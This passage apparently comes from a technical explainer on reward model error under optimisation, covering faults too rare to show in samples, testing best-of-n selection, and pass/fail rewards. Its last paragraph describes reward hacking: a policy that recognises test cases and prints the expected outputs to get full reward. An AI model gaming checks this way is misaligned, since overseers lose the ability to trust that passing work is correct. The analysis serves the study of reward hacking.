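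Stopping early can do harm where incorrect answers have a higher mean score and correct answers' scores vary more, but this happened in only 1.4% of cases. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 point reduces that share to 0.4%, and reduces the share of all cases covered from 71% to 57%.

### Faults too rare to appear in a sample

All these tests are limited by the number of responses they examine. Suppose a reward model has a fault that affects only the top fraction $\delta$ of responses by score. Gui and colleagues show that the fault can change the expected $V$ of best-of-$n$ by at most

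$$1 - (1 - \delta)^n \le n\delta$$

times the range of $V$. A fault in the top 1 in 10,000 changes the result by at most 1% of the range at $n = 100$, but by up to 63% at $n = 10{,}000$. It stays practically invisible until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$.

Tail estimates don't avoid this problem, because they depend on the pattern in the observed scores continuing beyond them. If one response in 100,000 contains a phrase that the reward model greatly overrates, a sample of 16,000 responses will miss it 85% of the time, and the scores in that sample could all be normal.

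For best-of-$n$, developers can test the selection strength they plan to use. To check best-of-1000, they could run it on 300 prompts and grade only the winning response to each. If none of the 300 winners is bad, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of best-of-1000 winners are bad. This test requires generating 300,000 responses but labeling only 300. It provides no evidence about best-of-100,000.

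Reinforcement learning is harder to test this way because it has no fixed limit on how much more likely a response can become. Developers need to check outputs of the trained policy and repeat the check as training continues. Even then, a policy that produces an extreme failure once in 1,000 responses would pass a check of 300 outputs 74% of the time.

### Rewards that only pass or fail

Many systems now train on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final answer matches the expected one. $U$ and $V$ are then each 0 or 1. The error is $+1$ when a wrong answer passes (a false positive), $-1$ when a right answer fails (a false negative), and 0 otherwise.

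This error is bounded, so it cannot be heavy-tailed. It also cannot be independent of $V$ unless the check is perfect, because only wrong answers can have an error of $+1$ and only right answers can have an error of $-1$. The natural model therefore has two separate error rates. Let $p$ be the share of right answers under the reference policy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that pass, and $g$ the share of right answers that fail. Among the answers that pass, the share that is right is

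$$\frac{p(1 - g)}{p(1 - g) + (1 - p) f}.$$

Suppose a check passes 2% of wrong answers and every right answer. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, 85% of the answers that pass are right. If it solves the problem only once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 5% are right. The same check can therefore be reliable on easy problems and nearly useless on hard ones.

With random tie-breaking, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ approaches this share as $n$ grows and then levels off. The accuracy of a KL-penalized policy approaches the same level as the penalty weakens, because both methods treat all passing answers alike. As long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones, accuracy does not later decline under either method.

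Training without a KL penalty has no such protection. A policy that always produces the same kind of false positive, such as a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results, receives the maximum reward. A real solution receives no more, so the outcome depends on which is easier to find during training. In the example with a 10% success rate, false positives make up 1.8% of the reference policy's answers, and a policy could produce only false positives at a KL divergence of just 4 nats from the reference. The corrupted-reward model describes this situation better than any model of random noise.
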